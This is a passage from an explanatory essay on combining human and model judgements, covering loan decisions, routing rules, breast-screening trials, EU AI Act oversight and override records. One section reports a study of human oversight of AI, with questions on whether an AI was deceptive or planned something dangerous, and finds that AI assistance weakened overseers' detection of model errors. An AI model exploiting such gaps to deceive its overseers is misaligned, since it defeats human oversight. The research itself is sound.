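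A program that averages two recorded estimates at least avoids a mistake people make when they combine estimates in their heads. Suppose an applicant would have an even chance of repaying, but two missed payments lower the odds to 1 to 4, a probability of 0.20. The model and the officer both see the missed payments, so both arrive at 0.20. If the officer then treats the model's figure as separate evidence, the odds fall by the same factor again, and the estimate drops to about 0.06. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, call this correlation neglect. In their mathematical model, if the person and the AI share most of their evidence, an assisted person is never the best option, and the best decision-maker changes from the person alone to the AI alone as the AI improves. This result depends on their assumption that people ignore the overlap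 completely.

### Entering a human rating as a feature

A lender can also ask its officers to rate each applicant from 1 to 5 before they see the model's output, and add the rating to the data as another feature. The fitting procedure then determines how much the rating counts. If officers' impressions don't predict repayment, cross-validation should show that the rating doesn't improve predictions, and a penalty will push its weight towards zero. If the ratings are useful only for some applicants, such as people with no credit history, a tree can use them only for those applicants.

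A rating has the same weaknesses as other features. Officers who rate old applications after learning who defaulted will leak the outcome into the training data. A weight fitted to experienced officers' ratings may be wrong for new officers' ratings. With few past cases, adding the rating makes the model more likely to fit noise.

The rating also handles broken-leg cases poorly, because in a linear model each point on the scale changes the prediction by the same amount for every applicant. If applicant E's officer learns of his illness and gives him the lowest rating, the prediction might fall only from 0.70 to 0.60, when 0.10 would be closer. The lender would still need a separate way to deal with rare, decisive facts.

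Tan and colleagues also tried this arrangement on only the defendants for whom COMPAS and the human score disagreed. On this group, COMPAS had an AUC of 0.49 and the human score 0.56. A random forest that used the defendants' features and both scores reached 0.60, but one without the COMPAS score reached 0.59, so adding COMPAS improved the result very little.

The COMPAS score and the human score were both right for 49.0% of all defendants, only COMPAS for 16.2%, only the human score for 15.9%, and neither for 18.9%. Someone who always knew which score to believe would have been right 81% of the time. But the defendants for whom COMPAS was right looked much like those for whom the workers were right. Both scores depended mainly on age and the number of earlier offences, and the workers had no information from outside the file. The result is therefore weak evidence about a probation officer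 who has met the defendant.

### Routing each case to the model or a person

Routing uses only one judgement per case, either the model's or a person's. A typical rule is to use the model's prediction when its confidence is high and otherwise pass the case to a person. The earlier example, in which a reviewer saw only 200 borderline cases, was a simple form of routing. It worked because the model's probabilities correctly identified those cases.

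*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this holds. The researchers collected 3,957 questions of the kind that come up in overseeing AI systems, such as whether an AI was being deceptive or had planned something dangerous. They recruited 416 people online and, for each question, took the most common answer among three people. Claude Sonnet, a language model, answered the same questions.

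| Who was right | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Both | 49.8% |
| Only the people | 12.7% |
| Only the model | 15.5% |
| Neither | 22.0% |

The people were right on 62.5% of the questions and the model on 65.3%. A perfect router, which picks the right answer whenever either of them gives it, would reach 78.0%. When only one of them is right, it is the model 55% of the time, so a router has to choose correctly in more than 55% of those cases to improve on always choosing the model.

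Shi and colleagues tried several ways to combine model and human judgement. One router picked whichever answer had the higher confidence, another passed the question to people when the model's confidence fell below a threshold, and a third predicted separately whether each answer was right. They tested these in 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, adjustment method and pairing of people with a model. Even when they kept the router that did best on the test questions in each combination, the average result was 0.3 percentage points below the better of the people and the model.

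Picking the router by its test score favours routing, because the router picked was probably also lucky. But the comparison is demanding of routing too, because a real organisation wouldn't always know beforehand whether its staff or its model was better at a given task.

The routers failed mainly because confidence only weakly predicted who was right. Sonnet's stated confidence had an AUC of 0.73 for telling its right answers from its wrong ones, and agreement among the people had an AUC of 0.64. Improving the calibration of the confidence figures did not reliably help, because rescaling them without changing their order can't separate right from wrong answers any better.

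People still had more to add than a second AI would have had, because their errors had a correlation of about 0.41 with the models' errors, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet's and Gemini's. People with AI assistance lacked much of this advantage. In one version, Sonnet offered up to three possible answers with reasons. In the other, Gemini divided the question into smaller ones and filled in most of the answers itself. On questions the model got wrong, people's accuracy was 20.6% with Sonnet's suggestions, compared with 36.7% without, and 21.8% with Gemini's help, compared with 36.2% without. People with assistance were more accurate on questions the model got right, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. But a router can gain from people only on questions that they get right and the model gets wrong, and the share of these fell from 12.7% to about 7% with Sonnet's help.

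The comparison between assisted and unassisted people is observational. Shi and colleagues collected the groups' answers in separate studies and have no record of assigning people at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. A difference in general ability seems unlikely to explain the results, because it should have moved accuracy in the same direction on both kinds of question. The study used language models, so its exact figures don't carry over to a loan model. Routing would probably work less well with an overfitted loan model, as would reviewing only borderline cases.

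A router can also send a person only part of a case. In *When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026), a language model rates a scientific paper on ten aspects, such as novelty and soundness. A program then decides which aspects a human reviewer should rate as well, and a fitted model uses all of these ratings to predict the paper's final review score. On about 3,400 conference papers, the fitted model predicted the score about as well with 20% to 30% of the human ratings as with all of them.

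In the linear version of the method, asking the human about an aspect helps more if the aspect matters more to the final score and if the AI's ratings leave more uncertainty about the human's answer. When the uncertainties about different aspects are unrelated, asking about one reduces the squared error by its squared weight times its remaining variance. If soundness has a weight of 0.5 and a remaining variance of 0.4, the reduction is 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.10. If clarity has a weight of 0.2 and a remaining variance of 1, the reduction is 0.04, so the reviewer should spend the time on soundness even though the AI predicts the clarity rating less well.

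The same idea could help a lender decide which fact an officer should check. But the study treats the human ratings as correct and predicts the reviewers' scores. It shows how to reproduce human opinion with less work, which is useful only if the opinion is good.

### Two readers and a rule for disagreement

Many breast screening programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram, so they need a rule for when only one radiologist sees something suspicious. The table shows how different rules would perform for 10,000 women, 60 of whom have cancer, if each radiologist detected 80% of cancers and wrongly flagged 5% of the other women, and the radiologists' errors were independent.

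| Rule | Cancers found | Women recalled without cancer |
|---|---|---|
| One reader decides | 48 | 497 |
| Recall if either reader flags | 58 | 969 |
| Recall only if both flag | 38 | 25 |
| A third reader settles disagreements | 54 | 72 |

Real readers tend to miss the same difficult cancers, so the differences between rules are smaller in practice. The best rule also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Replacing one of the readers with an AI does not settle which rule to use.

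The largest trial in this area is MASAI, which randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI support. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the procedure in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. The AI gave every mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, about a tenth of the total. The radiologists could see the score. For scores of 8 and above, they first looked at the mammogram without marks and could then see marks on suspicious areas. They could refer difficult cases to a meeting of two radiologists. The AI never cleared or recalled a woman by itself.

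The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it narrowly did so, but it did not show that AI support reduces interval cancers. Screening with AI support detected a larger share of cancers (80.5% compared with 73.8%), and 98.5% of women without cancer got a correct negative result in both groups. In an earlier analysis of the first 80,000 women, Lång and colleagues found that AI support reduced the number of readings by 44%.

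This is much better evidence than most experiments on overrides provide, because the trial was large and randomized and followed real patients. But it had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it can't show whether the radiologists improved on the AI. It also tested the whole procedure at once, so the effect of the risk scores can't be separated from that of the marks.

The trial is even weaker evidence about reviewing a small feature-based model. The AI's developers trained and tested it on more than 200,000 examinations from over ten countries, including more than 10,000 cancers, so fitted noise is probably a small part of its error. A hospital's score fitted to 50 deaths is much less reliable. The radiologists could also look at the area the AI marked and judge whether it was suspicious, whereas a doctor who sees a weight of 0.3 on a blood test has no comparable way to check it.

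Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) tested AI in place of the second human reader in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*. They used old mammograms from two London centres and asked pairs of readers to settle disagreements. The results for 45,602 women were about as good as with two human readers, and reading time was an estimated 40% lower, but more cases needed settling.

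With the AI as second reader, at least one of the two readers flagged about a third of the cancers that later appeared between screening rounds or at the next one. After pairs of readers had settled the disagreements, only 8% to 9% of these cancers remained flagged. The pairs overruled the AI on 93 women who did have cancer, but they also cancelled roughly 3,900 recalls of women without cancer, so the missed cancers don't show that they should have deferred to the AI. The researchers knew the position of 84 of the overruled cancers, and in 36 of these the AI had not marked the right place. The AI's output gave the readers no good way to tell its early detections from its many false alarms.

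Second readers' extra suspicion of an AI doesn't necessarily make up for a weak first reading either. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) found that the odds of a second reader correcting a wrong first reading were about twice as high when it came from an AI as when it came from a radiologist. But the AI raised many more false alarms than the radiologists, so the final decisions were right in 80.8% of cases when the AI read first and 85.0% when a radiologist did.

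*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes a more cautious rule. Two or three people first read the mammogram without seeing the AI's opinion. Senior readers look again, with the AI's marks, only if the first readers clear a woman whom the AI has flagged. This keeps the first judgements independent and uses the AI only to look for missed cancers, but it doesn't reduce the amount of reading.

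Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, analysed such rules mathematically and examined seven clinical case studies. They found that a combination beats both of its members only if each can correct enough of the other's errors. They also warn of a "dominance trap", in which an AI is so much better than the people that they stop correcting it, and its remaining errors go uncorrected. Replacing it with an even better AI would reduce the number of errors, but it wouldn't lead people to start correcting them again.

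### What the rules require of reviewers

Some organisations have to provide human oversight whether or not it makes their decisions more accurate. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires makers of "high-risk" systems, including many that assess people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For some uses of remote biometric identification, such as matching faces at a distance, Article 14 also requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

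These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

Article 14 mostly concerns what reviewers must be able to do. It doesn't set a share of errors they must catch. Telling reviewers about automation bias may do little to prevent it. The article also suits the review of individual cases better than the review of the model itself, so it offers little protection against overfitting.

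Guidance for banks puts more weight on model review. In 2011, two American regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, asked banks to subject their models to "effective challenge". This means critical analysis by people who are independent of the model's developers, know enough to find its weaknesses, and have enough influence to get them fixed. American regulators have since revised their guidance and given banks more freedom to match the checks to the risk. Under principles that took effect in May 2024, Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority asks banks with approved internal capital models to have independent validators challenge how their models are built and used. Such validators can ask how many features the developers tried and can rerun the tests, so they are much more likely than a loan officer to find overfitting.

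The 2011 guidance also told banks to record and analyse overrides. It said that if overrides are very common, or consistently improve on the model, the model probably needs revising.

### Green's objection

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of algorithms in government. He argues that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them. Requiring oversight can then create a false sense of security and make it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty model. If something goes wrong, the agency and the company that sold the model can blame the official who approved the output.

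Before an agency adopts a model, Green would require it to justify using one for that decision at all and to provide evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

There are reasons besides average accuracy to require oversight anyway. Nobody knew about the technical fault that corrupted the child welfare scores, so no test in advance could have measured how well the call workers would handle it. They limited the damage because they had other information and the authority to use it. People affected by a decision also need someone who can listen to new facts and change the outcome. Applicant E could reasonably complain if no one at the bank could correct a wrong entry in his file, even if such corrections were too rare to affect the bank's accuracy.

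These arguments support having a person with real authority, but they don't address Green's complaint that a reviewer can make a bad model look acceptable. An overfitted model should fail its tests whether or not anyone reviews its outputs. It seems best to keep the duty but not to count it as a safeguard against the model's errors until somebody has measured how many of them reviewers catch. Lenders and hospitals could measure this, although most would have to keep better records.

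### Learning from overrides

An organisation can find out whether a person and a model do better together only after the outcomes are known. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, point out that the result is therefore a record of past performance, and a reviewer can't use it to decide which judgement to trust in the case at hand. They also want organisations to report how much time and effort the gain takes.

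For each case, a useful record would contain the judgement the reviewer made before seeing the model's output, that output, the model's version, the final decision, and the reason for any override. The reviewer should write down the reason before the outcome is known, because people can fit a reason to whatever outcome occurred, just as they can fit their expectations to a model's weights after seeing them. A program adds the outcome later.

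The reviewer's first judgement is the part most likely to be missing. With it, the organisation can see how good the reviewer is without the model and how often the reviewer gives up a right answer, as many participants did in the heart-sound study. The organisation can also calculate what an average or a router would have achieved on the same cases, without changing any decisions.

Overrides take a long time to evaluate. The reviewer in the earlier break-even example was right in 40 of 85 overrides, or 47%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 58%, so it is too early to tell whether the overrides help or harm. Reliably distinguishing 47% from 50% would take over 1,000 overrides.

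Grouping overrides by reason can give an answer sooner if some reasons are much better than others. For example, officers might have been right in 26 of 30 overrides based on a document, such as a doctor's letter, but in only 12 of 30 based on an applicant's manner. But this is another search through noisy data. If a lender sorts its overrides into 20 reasons with 30 cases each, and none is better than a coin flip, the best will still be right in about 20 of its 30 cases by chance. The lender should choose the categories in advance and check any promising reason on the following year's overrides.

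The records will also lack outcomes for refused applicants. If the lender approves a small random share of them to fill this gap, it should include some whom officers refused when the model recommended approval. With 100 such loans, the standard error of the repayment rate would be about five percentage points.

Courts and hotlines can't randomly release dangerous defendants or ignore reports about children. They can sometimes use differences that already exist, as the researchers did with the bail judges' rota. Otherwise, a second reviewer can judge a random sample of cases without seeing the first decision. This shows how much the decision depends on who makes it, though it doesn't reveal the true outcome.

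Random audits should include cases where the reviewer accepted the model's output, because a log of overrides doesn't record the errors that reviewers missed. An organisation can also mix a few closed cases with known outcomes into the reviewers' work, including some that the model got wrong. It can then directly estimate how many of the model's errors reviewers correct and how many correct outputs they overturn, which are the two numbers used in the break-even condition.

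If overrides made for a particular reason keep turning out to be correct, the lender should consider adding a question about it to the application form. The next version of the model can then use the answer for every applicant, if there are enough cases to estimate its weight.
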